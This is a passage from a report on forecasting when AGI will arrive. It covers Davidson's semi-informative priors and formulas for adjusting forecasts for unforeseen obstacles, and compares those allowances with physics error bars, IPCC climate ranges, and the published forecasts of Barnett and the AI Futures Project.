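Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, *f*. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explanation of his work, gives his best guess for *f* as 4 percent, but that figure is his probability of AGI by 2036. Using 4 percent as *f* would give about 15 percent by 2036.

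The start date matters much less. A case could be argued for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally would add thousands of failures, but Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, which was very slow for most of that time. The whole period before 1956 then counts as only 139 trials, and including it lowers the probability by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.1 percent. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the probability from 4.2 to 4.8 percent.

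### Researchers and computing power as trials

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because AI research has grown much faster than most fields. Davidson's second version counts each 1 percent increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

He assumes that the calendar-year figures would be right for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930. Counts of published papers suggest that AI grew at about 11 percent, which means roughly two and a half times as many trials per year. This gives 160 failures by 2020 instead of 64, and 40 further chances by 2036 instead of 16. The probability is then 40/499, or 8 percent. The number of chances rises two and a half times, but the probability less than doubles because faster growth also adds failures.

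His third version counts each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. To use it, Davidson has to estimate how much research a doubling of computing power is equivalent to. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. He gives AGI by 2036 a 7 percent chance if spending on the largest training run reaches $100 million by then, and a 13 percent chance if it reaches $100 billion.

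He averages these results with three models that tie AGI to the computation in a human childhood and early adulthood, or in the whole of animal evolution. These three models give higher figures, and in two of them the count of failures starts so late that it includes hardly any. The overall average is 15 percent.

Davidson combines the three kinds of trial by giving each an initial weight of 30 percent and putting the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts for the failures so far by reducing the weight of any version that made AGI by 2020 likely. For example, someone who starts with a 20 percent weight on impossibility and otherwise uses calendar years with an *f* of 1/100 should have raised the weight on impossibility to 29 percent by 2020.

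Davidson's central estimate is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. His range for 2036 is 1 to 18 percent, which reflects different sets of assumptions and is not a statistical confidence interval. The low end combines several pessimistic assumptions, including an *f* of 1/1,000 and no weight on computing power. The high end combines several optimistic ones, including an *f* of 1/100 and mostly late starting dates. He also calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

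### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the model treats research as a series of independent attempts with equal chances of success, when later work builds on earlier work and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson accepts this and tests a model in which AGI has several independent parts and arrives only when all of them are complete. He keeps the probability of success within a century unchanged. With an *f* of 1/300 in the original model, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two parts and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The new model makes early success much less likely, so more of the century's probability falls in later decades. A model in which the steps must come in order gives similar results after about fifty years of research.

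This reply only works for someone who has no idea how many parts remain. Suppose instead that she knows three independent parts are still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous *f* of 1/2, each part has only a 20 percent chance of being finished by 2036, and the chance that all three are finished is 0.8 percent. Davidson leaves out such knowledge because using it would require judging the state of AI.

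A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* went further and called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability. However, Davidson mostly derives *f* by working backwards from the chance of success within fifty or a hundred years, rather than by thinking about 1957. He argues that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a curve over dates, and he expects any other reasonable curve based on the same judgements to change the result by less than a factor of two. *f* is therefore meaningful, though the judgements behind it are no better founded.

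In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader raised another objection to those judgements, which is that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. If the method predicted that most of them would arrive soon, something would be wrong with it. Davidson uses this test to set one of his upper limits on *f*. He assumes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that fewer than one in twenty would succeed within a decade, which keeps *f* below 1/100, but he gives very little weight to the exact figure. He had also not tested the method on past predictions, and suggested trying it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter.

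An academic who reviewed the work before publication objected to expressing this much ignorance as a single probability measure. A person gives heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin she knows is fair and for a coin whose bias she knows nothing about. The reviewer wanted to keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and to use a decision rule that accounts for the lack of confidence.

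In reply, Davidson agreed that merging the distributions suits people who maximise expected value but may not suit others. In his example, preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near under one of five equally weighted distributions and far away under the other four. Preparing is then worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value does not prepare. But preparing when AGI is far away loses only 1, while not preparing when it is near loses 2, so someone who wants to minimise their largest possible regret does prepare. Davidson had started with the simplest analysis, and comparing decision rules properly would have meant working out the possible actions and their consequences.

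The objection applies more to the published 8 percent than to the model behind it. Two people who both give AGI a 1 percent chance in the first year can use different values of *v*, and the less confident one will change her mind faster. A single figure for 2036 leaves out this difference, which the model includes.

The same reviewer suspected that ten clever people could think of relevant factors that Davidson had missed, and wanted him to treat unknown unknowns explicitly. Davidson agreed that his work probably left some factors out and said that readers should treat it as one perspective. So even a forecast that uses this little knowledge of AI needs an allowance for factors its author has not thought of.

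### When the method helps

Davidson offers his estimate as a starting point that other evidence can raise or lower. He notes that expert surveys gave higher probabilities than his and says that people who trust those surveys should raise their estimates towards them. The method adds little when better evidence is available, such as a phone maker's announced release date or decades of steady growth towards a known threshold.

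Davidson's formula can also supply a fallback distribution for a forecaster to mix with her main model. But its 2.6 percent for 2036 is the right fallback only if she would also disregard everything AI systems have achieved since 1956. A forecaster may doubt that the trend in past test scores leads to AGI by 2036 and still think those scores make AGI more likely than it seemed in 1956. Her fallback should then be higher than 2.6 percent, but the formula does not show how much higher.

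## How is an allowance for unforeseen obstacles calculated?

Forecasters can lower a model's probability of AGI by a given year in several ways, and the choice of formula affects some years much more than others. As an invented example, suppose the waiting time for AGI, counted from 1 January 2027, is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Suppose also that the median is 5 years and that sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 0.8. About two-thirds of the probability then lies within a factor of 2.2 (*e*^0.8) of the median, between 2.2 and 11.1 years.

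The probability that AGI has arrived after *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/5) / 0.8),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The start of 2035 is eight years away, so *t* is 8. The logarithm of 8/5 is 0.47, dividing by 0.8 gives 0.59, and Φ(0.59) is 72 percent. The same steps give 26 percent by the start of 2030 and 97 percent by the start of 2050.

### Five adjustments to one model

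If a forecaster thinks every step towards AGI will take longer than the model assumes, they can multiply all the waiting times by a factor *k*. The adjusted probability is then *F*(*t*/*k*). If *k* is 1.5, eight calendar years count as 5.3 years in the model, and the probability for 2035 falls to 53 percent.

Another forecaster may trust the model's pace but think something could interrupt it. If a delay of *d* years has probability *p*, the adjusted probability is (1 − *p*)*F*(*t*) + *pF*(*t* − *d*). With a 40 percent chance of a five-year delay, the adjusted probability for 2035 is 0.6 × 72.2 + 0.4 × 26.2, or 54 percent. The second term is zero for 2030, because a five-year delay would not be over by then.

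A forecaster who thinks the whole model may be wrong can put a weight *w* on a fallback distribution *B*(*t*). The adjusted probability is then (1 − *w*)*F*(*t*) + *wB*(*t*). The fallback here has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, so *B*(*t*) is 1 − 0.99^*t*, or 7.7 percent by 2035. With a weight of 25 percent, the adjusted probability for 2035 is 56 percent.

The simplest adjustment multiplies every probability by a constant. Multiplying by 0.8 is the same as putting a 20 percent weight on a scenario in which AGI never arrives, so the adjusted probability cannot exceed 80 percent for any year, however distant. A forecaster who only wants to be cautious about the 2030s may not intend that limit.

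The last adjustment raises sigma, here from 0.8 to 1.4, and keeps the median at 5 years. It suits a forecaster who thinks the model understates the uncertainty but does not know whether its forecast is too early or too late.

| Adjustment | Formula | By start of 2030 | By start of 2035 | By start of 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model output) | *F*(*t*) | 26% | 72% | 97% | January 2032 |
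| All waiting times stretched by 1.5 | *F*(*t*/1.5) | 13% | 53% | 92% | July 2034 |
| 40% chance of a five-year delay | 0.6*F*(*t*) + 0.4*F*(*t* − 5) | 16% | 54% | 96% | July 2034 |
| 25% weight on the fallback | 0.75*F*(*t*) + 0.25(1 − 0.99^*t*) | 20% | 56% | 78% | September 2033 |
| Every probability multiplied by 0.8 | 0.8*F*(*t*) | 21% | 58% | 78% | June 2033 |
| Sigma widened to 1.4 | Φ(ln(*t*/5) / 1.4) | 36% | 63% | 86% | January 2032 |

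### Effects on early and late dates

Widening the distribution raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 26 to 36 percent. It moves probability from the middle to both ends, so very early and very late dates both become more likely. The average waiting time also rises, from 6.9 to 13.3 years, because the late dates are much further from the median than the early ones. A forecaster who responds to unknown unknowns by being less sure of everything therefore raises the probability of AGI by 2030, whereas a conservative adjustment would lower it.

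To make late dates more likely without making early ones more likely, she also has to raise the median. Keeping the probability of AGI by 2030 at 26 percent with a sigma of 1.4 requires a median of 7.3 years. The probability is then 52 percent by 2035 and 79 percent by 2050.

The possible delay takes 18 points off the probability for 2035 but only 1 point off the probability for 2050. By 2050 even the delayed scenarios have had 18 years of progress, and 95 percent of them have reached AGI. Doubt about the model still lowers the 2050 probability by 19 points through the fallback, because a worthless model is worthless for both years. A longer delay would also matter more in 2050. A 40 percent chance of a thirty-year delay would reduce the probability for that year to 58 percent.

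The delay and the fallback give nearly the same answer for 2035, at 54 and 56 percent, but their answers for 2050 differ by 18 points. The gap grows if each adjustment is set to give exactly 50 percent for 2035:

| Adjustment | By start of 2030 | By start of 2035 | By start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waiting times stretched by 1.6 | 11% | 50% | 91% |
| 48% chance of a five-year delay | 14% | 50% | 96% |
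| 34% weight on the fallback | 18% | 50% | 71% |
| Every probability multiplied by 0.69 | 18% | 50% | 67% |

Widening is not in this table because it cannot produce the result. With the median fixed at five years, the probability of AGI by any later date stays above 50 percent, however large sigma is.

If a forecaster publishes only that she lowered her 2035 figure from 72 to 50 percent, readers can't tell what she thinks about 2050, for which the four versions range from 67 to 96 percent. She also needs to say what kind of failure she has in mind, and that reason has to fit the other target years too.

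### Mistakes in applying the formulas

Replacing an uncertain delay with its average gives the wrong probability. A 40 percent chance of losing five years is an average loss of two years, but subtracting two years from every scenario gives *F*(1), or 2 percent, for 2030, when the correct figure is 16 percent. The result is too low because most of the chance of AGI by 2030 comes from scenarios in which nothing goes wrong, and the subtraction delays those too. For 2035 the same method gives a result that is too high, 59 percent instead of 54.

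A forecaster who combines adjustments may count the same doubt twice. Stretching the waiting times by 1.5 and then giving the fallback a 25 percent weight lowers the probability of AGI by 2035 to 42 percent, compared with 53 or 56 percent for either change alone. Making both changes is reasonable only if the forecaster has a separate reason for each.

The weights also need to change as time passes. Suppose that 2035 begins without AGI. The model gave this a 28 percent chance and the fallback gave it a 92 percent chance, so the result counts against the model. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on the fallback rises from 25 percent to

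(0.25 × 0.92) / (0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.28),

or 52 percent. A forecaster who runs the old model again in 2035 and mixes in the fallback at 25 percent has ignored eight years of evidence about whether the model works. If she has built a new model by then, she needs a new weight for it, and the failure of the old one is a reason for setting that weight higher than before.

### Where the fallback formula comes from

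The stretch factor and the multiplier are rules of thumb, but the fallback mixture follows from the laws of probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) derived it in *Probing the Improbable* for risks whose scientifically calculated probabilities are often minute, such as asteroid impacts or a particle collider destroying the Earth.

They point out that a calculation only gives the probability of an event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Call the event *X* and the soundness of the argument *A*. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the law of total probability gives

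P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. The reader's estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the possibility that the argument is flawed.

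For the invented model, let *X* be the arrival of AGI by the start of 2035 and let *A* mean that the model is sound. P(*X* | *A*) is the model's output of 72.2 percent, P(not *A*) is the 25 percent weight, and P(*X* | not *A*) is the fallback's 7.7 percent. The formula gives 0.75 × 72.2 + 0.25 × 7.7, which rounds to 56 percent, as in the first table.

Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that, in general, extra uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it. Doubt raises a probability of one in a billion only because almost any alternative is higher, and it lowers a probability close to 100 percent because almost any alternative is lower. Doubt about an AGI model therefore lowers its probability only if the fallback is lower than the model, as it is in the example for all three target years. If a pessimistic model gave AGI a 0.5 percent chance by 2030, mixing in the same fallback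 with a 25 percent weight would raise the probability to 1.1 percent. Anyone who thinks that doubt about models always favours later dates is assuming that the models are more optimistic than the fallback.

The fallback's hazard of 1 percent a year is higher than the 0.27 percent implied by Davidson's preferred calendar-year prior, which doesn't account for what AI systems can do. Using his prior would lower the adjusted probability only from 56 to 55 percent for 2035, and from 78 to 74 percent for 2050. Changing the fallback's weight has a far larger effect, since raising it from 25 to 50 percent would lower the 2035 figure to 40 percent.

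### What counts as a flaw

To estimate the weight, Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background, such as Newtonian mechanics or the usual assumptions of a research field. The model applies the theory to one problem, and the calculations work out what the model implies. All three have to hold, and they treat errors of calculation as independent of the rest, so

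P(*A*) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations).

A forecaster who puts these chances at 90, 85 and 98 percent gets 75 percent for *A*, the weight on the model in the table. Splitting *A* into parts gives her smaller questions to answer, and there is evidence on some of them, but she still has to judge whether 90 or 85 percent is right.

Calculations often contain errors. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which 1 to 2 percent of hospital drug administrations had the wrong dose, about 11 percent of statistical results in two leading journals were flawed, and audits found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in actual use. If any error made an AGI model worthless, the spreadsheet figure would justify a fallback weight of 88 percent, and the probability of AGI by 2035 would drop to 15 percent.

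Most errors don't make a model unusable. Ord and colleagues only require a theory or model to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is strictly incorrect but adequate for many purposes. The weight on the fallback should therefore be the chance of a flaw large enough to make the forecaster discard the model, which is much smaller than the chance of any flaw.

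Retraction rates give a figure at the other extreme. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even a 1 percent weight on the fallback would lower the AGI forecast for 2035 only from 72.2 to 71.5 percent. But Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Journals also don't retract forecasts for turning out wrong.

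A range from 1 to 88 percent is too wide to be of much use. The formula also has a different role for AGI than for collider disasters. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly matters when the calculated probability is moderately high. Doubt about the model therefore noticeably changes a forecast of 72 percent only if the forecaster thinks the model has a substantial chance of failing.

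Using independent models can reduce the chance that a forecast rests entirely on unsound ones. If two models each have a 25 percent chance of being unsound, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is about 6 percent. This calculation does not apply to AGI models that extrapolate from the same benchmarks, because their failures are related.

### Error bars in physics

Evidence on the size of the adjustment has to come from other fields, where people stated their uncertainty and later learned the answer. Physics has the longest records, and it also has well-documented sources of error that nobody had anticipated. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes one at the Large Electron Positron collider. For the collider's first five years, nobody thought about how local trains might affect its measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a particle. Better monitoring then showed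 unexpected changes in the magnetic field, which physicists traced to current leaking from an electric railway through the machine's vacuum pipe.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants with later ones. They found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They report, for example, that Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge turned out fifteen years later to be off by 0.6 percent, or three times its stated standard deviation, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. They also describe six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations,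 so all six shared an error that their agreement did not reveal.

Henrion and Fischhoff defined a surprise index as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. The index would be 2 percent if the error bars were accurate and the errors normally distributed. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that it was between about 10 and 40 percent for the physical constants.

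Bailey later ran a much larger check, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. If the error bars were accurate and the errors followed a normal distribution, 95 percent of the differences would be smaller than 1.96 times the combined uncertainty. The limit that contained 95 percent of them was 3.5 times the combined uncertainty in medicine, 3.7 times in particle physics and 9.0 times in the comparisons between laboratories. It was 2.5 times for the properties of stable particles, which are easier to study.

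The size of the overconfidence varies a great deal. To cover 95 percent of the differences, the error bars would have needed to be 1.3 times as wide for stable particles and 4.6 times as wide for the laboratory comparisons. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also cite studies showing that meteorologists' rain probabilities are well calibrated and that doctors' estimates of patients' chances of survival are reasonably so. They attribute the meteorologists' success to frequent practice and quick feedback. AGI forecasters have neither, which is a reason to expect overconfidence but does not show how much.

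### Shlyakhter's inflation factors

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used records of this kind to develop a rule for widening uncertainty ranges. He assumed that the true standard deviation is *s* times the stated one, where *s* is at least 1 and varies from case to case. The values of *s* follow the upper half of a normal curve that peaks at 1 and has a spread of *u*. When *u* is 0, the stated uncertainty is correct. The average value of *s* is 1.8 when *u* is 1, and 3.4 when *u* is 3.

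The chance of an error larger than *x* stated standard deviations is then the average of 2(1 − Φ(*x*/*s*)) over the possible values of *s*. The chance of an error larger than two stated standard deviations is 5 percent if *u* is 0, about 25 percent if *u* is 1 and almost 50 percent if *u* is 3.

To estimate *u*, Shlyakhter compared old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with recent ones that were at least four times as precise. Between 15 and 30 percent of the old values were off by more than two standard deviations, and a *u* of about 1 fitted the data best. He then looked at the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985, and at American energy projections made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 for 1990. These came with low, central and high estimates instead of standard deviations, so he assumed that the forecasters were 68 percent sure the true value would fall between the low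 and high estimates. A *u* of about 3 fitted these projections best.

The 1987 energy projections had smaller errors than the 1983 projections, as one would expect with fewer years to go. But the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so they still missed by about as many standard deviations.

For a *u* of 1, a 95 percent range has to extend 3.8 stated standard deviations either side of the central estimate instead of 1.96. For a *u* of 3, his approximate formula gives about eight. He also applied the method to lognormal quantities, in a simulation of cancer risk from benzene in soil, and it can be applied to the invented AGI model in the same way. The start of 2035 is 0.59 standard deviations after the median on the logarithmic scale. With a *u* of 1, the average of 1 − Φ(0.59/*s*) is 36 percent. This is the chance that AGI has not arrived by then, so the chance that it has is 64 percent.

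| Stated uncertainty of the AGI model | By start of 2030 | By start of 2035 | By start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (*u* = 0) | 26% | 72% | 97% |
| As overconfident as physical measurements (*u* = 1) | 35% | 64% | 87% |
| As overconfident as population and energy projections (*u* = 3) | 40% | 59% | 75% |

Both corrections make AGI by 2030 more likely. Shlyakhter assumed that the central estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so his factors widen a distribution without shifting it. A forecaster who cites overconfidence in other fields as a reason to lower her probability of AGI by 2030 needs separate evidence that AGI forecasts tend to be too early.

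There are other reasons why she cannot simply borrow a value of *u*. Shlyakhter's projections were of quantities that already existed, such as a country's population, for dates 3 to 12 years ahead. AGI has never existed, and forecasts of it often run for decades. He also discarded every case with an error of ten standard deviations or more. He did this in physics to exclude major mistakes, and applying the same limit to the population projections left 114 of 164 countries. His factors therefore describe forecasts that were roughly on the right track. She can learn little from them about a model that fails completely, which is the case the fallback is meant to cover.

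Shlyakhter acknowledged that the available records are usually only partly relevant, and advised analysts to choose the one that most resembles their own case. For AGI that choice is a matter of judgement, and it changes the probability for 2050 by 12 points. He also recommended stating the safety factor clearly and applying it only after the ordinary analysis is finished, so that anyone who disagrees can remove it. This matters even more if the forecaster chose her sigma by judgement, because she may already have widened it to allow for surprises.

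Like forecasters, physicists must choose whether to favour safety over precision when they evaluate uncertainties, and *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) presents contrasting answers. A safety factor estimated from error bars that physicists tried to keep narrow would be too large for a forecaster who had already made theirs wide to be safe.

### Climate projections

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also makes an explicit allowance for what its models leave out. In a scenario with moderate emissions, 90 percent of its climate models' results for the warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 fall between 1.1°C (the 5th percentile) and 2.6°C (the 95th). Thompson, a researcher at the London School of Economics, explains that the IPCC calls this range only "likely", to account for additional uncertainties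 and different levels of confidence in the models. The IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of its 2013 assessment, defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100 percent and reserves "very likely" for 90 percent or more.

Thompson reads this as a two-in-three chance that the warming falls within the range. The models' results leave 10 percent outside it, so on that reading the IPCC's experts add about 24 percentage points for everything else. They treat warming over the next few decades similarly. *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5*, by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, reproduces a chart that shows a 90 percent range based on model trends alongside an overall assessed range that is only "likely".

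The invented AGI model can be treated the same way. Its 90 percent range is 1.3 to 18.6 years, or roughly May 2028 to August 2045. If that range really has only a 66 percent chance of containing the arrival date, and the remaining 34 percent is split equally between earlier and later dates, sigma has to rise from 0.8 to 1.38. This is almost the same as the widened sigma of 1.4 in the first table, so the probability for 2030 again rises to 36 percent.

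The equal split is this report's assumption. In its statement about the range, the IPCC does not specify how to divide the added probability between more and less warming. Putting all 24 points after August 2045 would make the adjustment to an AGI forecast conservative, while putting them all before May 2028 would make the forecast very aggressive.

Climate scientists also know much more about the process they are modelling. They can compare their models with more than a century of measured temperatures, and the models rest on physics that researchers have tested in many other ways. AGI forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to test their models against. This suggests that an AGI model needs a larger allowance than a climate model, but the IPCC's practice does not show how much larger. The 24 points are a judgement about the end of this century, which nobody can check for decades.

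## What adjustments have forecasters made, and how far did the numbers move?

Some forecasters have published a figure both before and after adjusting it, which shows how large their allowances are. They set nearly all of these allowances by judgement, without a formula like those above. They forecast different milestones, most of which are not quite AGI.

### Barnett's forecast of transformative AI

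In May 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives his definition of its arrival as the first year after 2022 in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent, or in which fewer than a billion people remain alive. AGI could exist well before any of these happened, because companies would still have to build enough hardware and put it to use.

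Barnett estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, then used trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms to project when a developer could afford it. He first set an upper limit by arguing that a model must be at least as competent as human scientists if nobody can tell its scientific papers from theirs. Based on research into how prediction errors shrink as computing power grows, he estimated that 10³⁵ operations would be enough to train such a model with 2022 algorithms. He expected the true requirement to be lower and centred his own estimate on 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms, so his first correction brought the forecast date forward.

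He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years, or by May 2038, if nothing big got in the way. This is a conditional forecast. It excludes coordinated delays, substantial regulation, war between great powers, a global depression, and the chance that his basic beliefs about reality are wrong. After he counted all potential delays and the uncertainty of the model, his median was about 20 years away. The distribution he published puts it at 2045:

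| Before the start of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2043 | 2045 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of transformative AI | 18% | 34% | 43% | 47% | 50% | 61% | 71% | 78% |

"Probably" implies more than 50 percent, so Barnett's conditional median was no later than May 2038, and the adjustment moved it at least six and a half years later. The probability for May 2038 fell from above 50 percent to about 40 percent, interpolating from the table. Only part of this change is an allowance for unknown unknowns, because Barnett also expected regulation to cause substantial delays, and he does not separate its effect from that of model error.

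The distribution peaks in 2029, but it also includes a 22 percent chance that transformative AI does not arrive this century. If Barnett had assumed that it would arrive this century, as the LEAP survey did for AGI, the median would have been late 2037.

Barnett revised the distribution after readers criticised it. His first version gave transformative AI a 2 percent chance before 2030. One reader pointed out that a model Davidson built in 2023 gave about 28 percent on aggressive settings, if nothing delayed AI development. The reader put the chance of no delay at at least one in five, which alone gives 5.6 percent (0.28 × 0.2). The reader added that doubt about a model should raise a figure as low as 2 percent. The fallback formula also raises it if the fallback is higher than 2 percent. Barnett raised the figure to 5 percent and later to 18, nine times the original, although Epoch AI describes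 the change to the distribution as slight.

Some of the trouble came from the sliders in Barnett's drawing tool, which made it hard to combine a very low probability before 2027 with a steep rise afterwards. He therefore accepted a higher probability before 2027 than he believed. An exact figure for one year on a chart like this may reflect a limit of the software.

Barnett also noted that his model omits an effect that would bring the date forward. AI could speed up growth in spending and improvements in hardware and algorithms, but the model assumes that all three continue at roughly their past rates. In Davidson's 2023 model, full automation comes around 2040 with this effect and in 2053 without it. A forecaster who adds years for unforeseen obstacles to a model like Barnett's has to decide whether those obstacles matter more than the omitted speedup.

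### The AI Futures model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. The group's members publish a model, their own settings for it, and their forecasts after adjusting the model's results.

The model starts from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks an AI system completes. It then fits an S-shaped curve to show how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the curve crosses 50 percent at tasks that take people two hours, the system's 50 percent time horizon is two hours. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

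The simplest forecast extends the horizon until it is long enough for the "automated coder" milestone, an AI that could replace an AGI developer's entire coding staff. Suppose the horizon is 10 hours, doubles every four months, and has to reach 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. That takes ten doublings, or 40 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take only 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The project prefers an accelerating trend like this, reasoning that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some point.

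*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends this extrapolation by tying the horizon to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. Effective compute may grow more slowly as chips, energy and investment run short, or faster as AI takes over more of the research. The authors choose a range of values for each uncertain quantity. Data support some of these ranges, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each simulation draws one value from every range and projects when the automated coder will arrive. After many simulations, the model's output for 2030 is the percentage in which the automated coder arrives before that year.

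The simulation then continues to what this report calls expert-level AI, which matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The project usually calls this AGI, a stricter definition than the one in this report. The automated coder is a step towards AGI under either definition.

### Lifland's later dates for coding

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, made his first published adjustment to the project's April 2025 model. The model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because his instinct was to allow for unknown unknowns. He has since said that 2030 looks closer to the truth.

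In December 2025 Lifland adjusted the new model in the same direction, moving the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. One reason was again that the model might have limitations and mistakes that nobody had found. The other was that the model assumes progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would delay the milestone a bit, especially if developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data. Because a shortage of data is a known obstacle, only part of the shift of about a year and a half is an allowance for unknown ones.

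Lifland wanted a smaller allowance for mistakes than in April because the authors had tested the new model much more thoroughly and it was less likely to contain bugs or simple conceptual errors. This fits the fallback formula, since testing that finds and removes flaws should reduce the weight on the fallback.

The published dates barely show the difference. In April 2025, the wait for the superhuman coder went from 3.7 years to about 5.2, if "2030" means the middle of the year. That is a stretch factor of 1.4, or 1.3 if "2030" means January. In December, the wait for the automated coder went from about 4.9 years to 6.5, a factor of 1.3. But the December increase includes the allowance for data, so only part of it was for unknown mistakes.

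The late tail moved much further than the median. The wait until the 90th percentile grew from about 36 years to 59, a factor of 1.6. If every wait had grown by the same factor as the median wait, the 90th percentile would have moved from 2062 only to the early 2070s, so Lifland must also have given more weight to very late dates. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's website, one author explains why forecasts of later dates can also be less certain. In the model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

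When the project replaced its April 2025 model, the dates moved by more than Lifland's allowance of one to two years. With every setting at its median, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, or September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new one put it in December 2031. The authors break down the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

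| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Updated settings, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The change in the first row partly reflects a bug and an assumption the authors had not noticed they were making, which was that software improvements never become harder to find. The assumption was an unknown unknown, and it was discovered within nine months. Some of the change in the second row, by contrast, reflects new evidence about the time horizon.

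### Lifland's earlier date for expert-level AI

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives Lifland's median for expert-level AI as January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's date. He adjusts the automated coder forecast in the opposite direction, to about a year and a half later than the model's.

He thinks the model underestimates the speed of progress after the automated coder, because it leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. In December he had raised the chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years from 43 to 60 percent. He still expected that correcting the model's unknown mistakes would slow its forecast of progress at this stage, but he thought the omissions he could name mattered more.

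His medians for the two milestones are therefore two and a half years apart, compared with about five and a half in the model. He raised the model's probability of AGI by 2036, as the project defines AGI, even though he moved the automated coder later.

### Kokotajlo's wider range

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project with Lifland, uses the same model with different settings. In December 2025 he was unsure at first whether to make its forecast earlier or later. He felt that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, and he had private information that pointed to earlier dates. But he wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates, and he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend.

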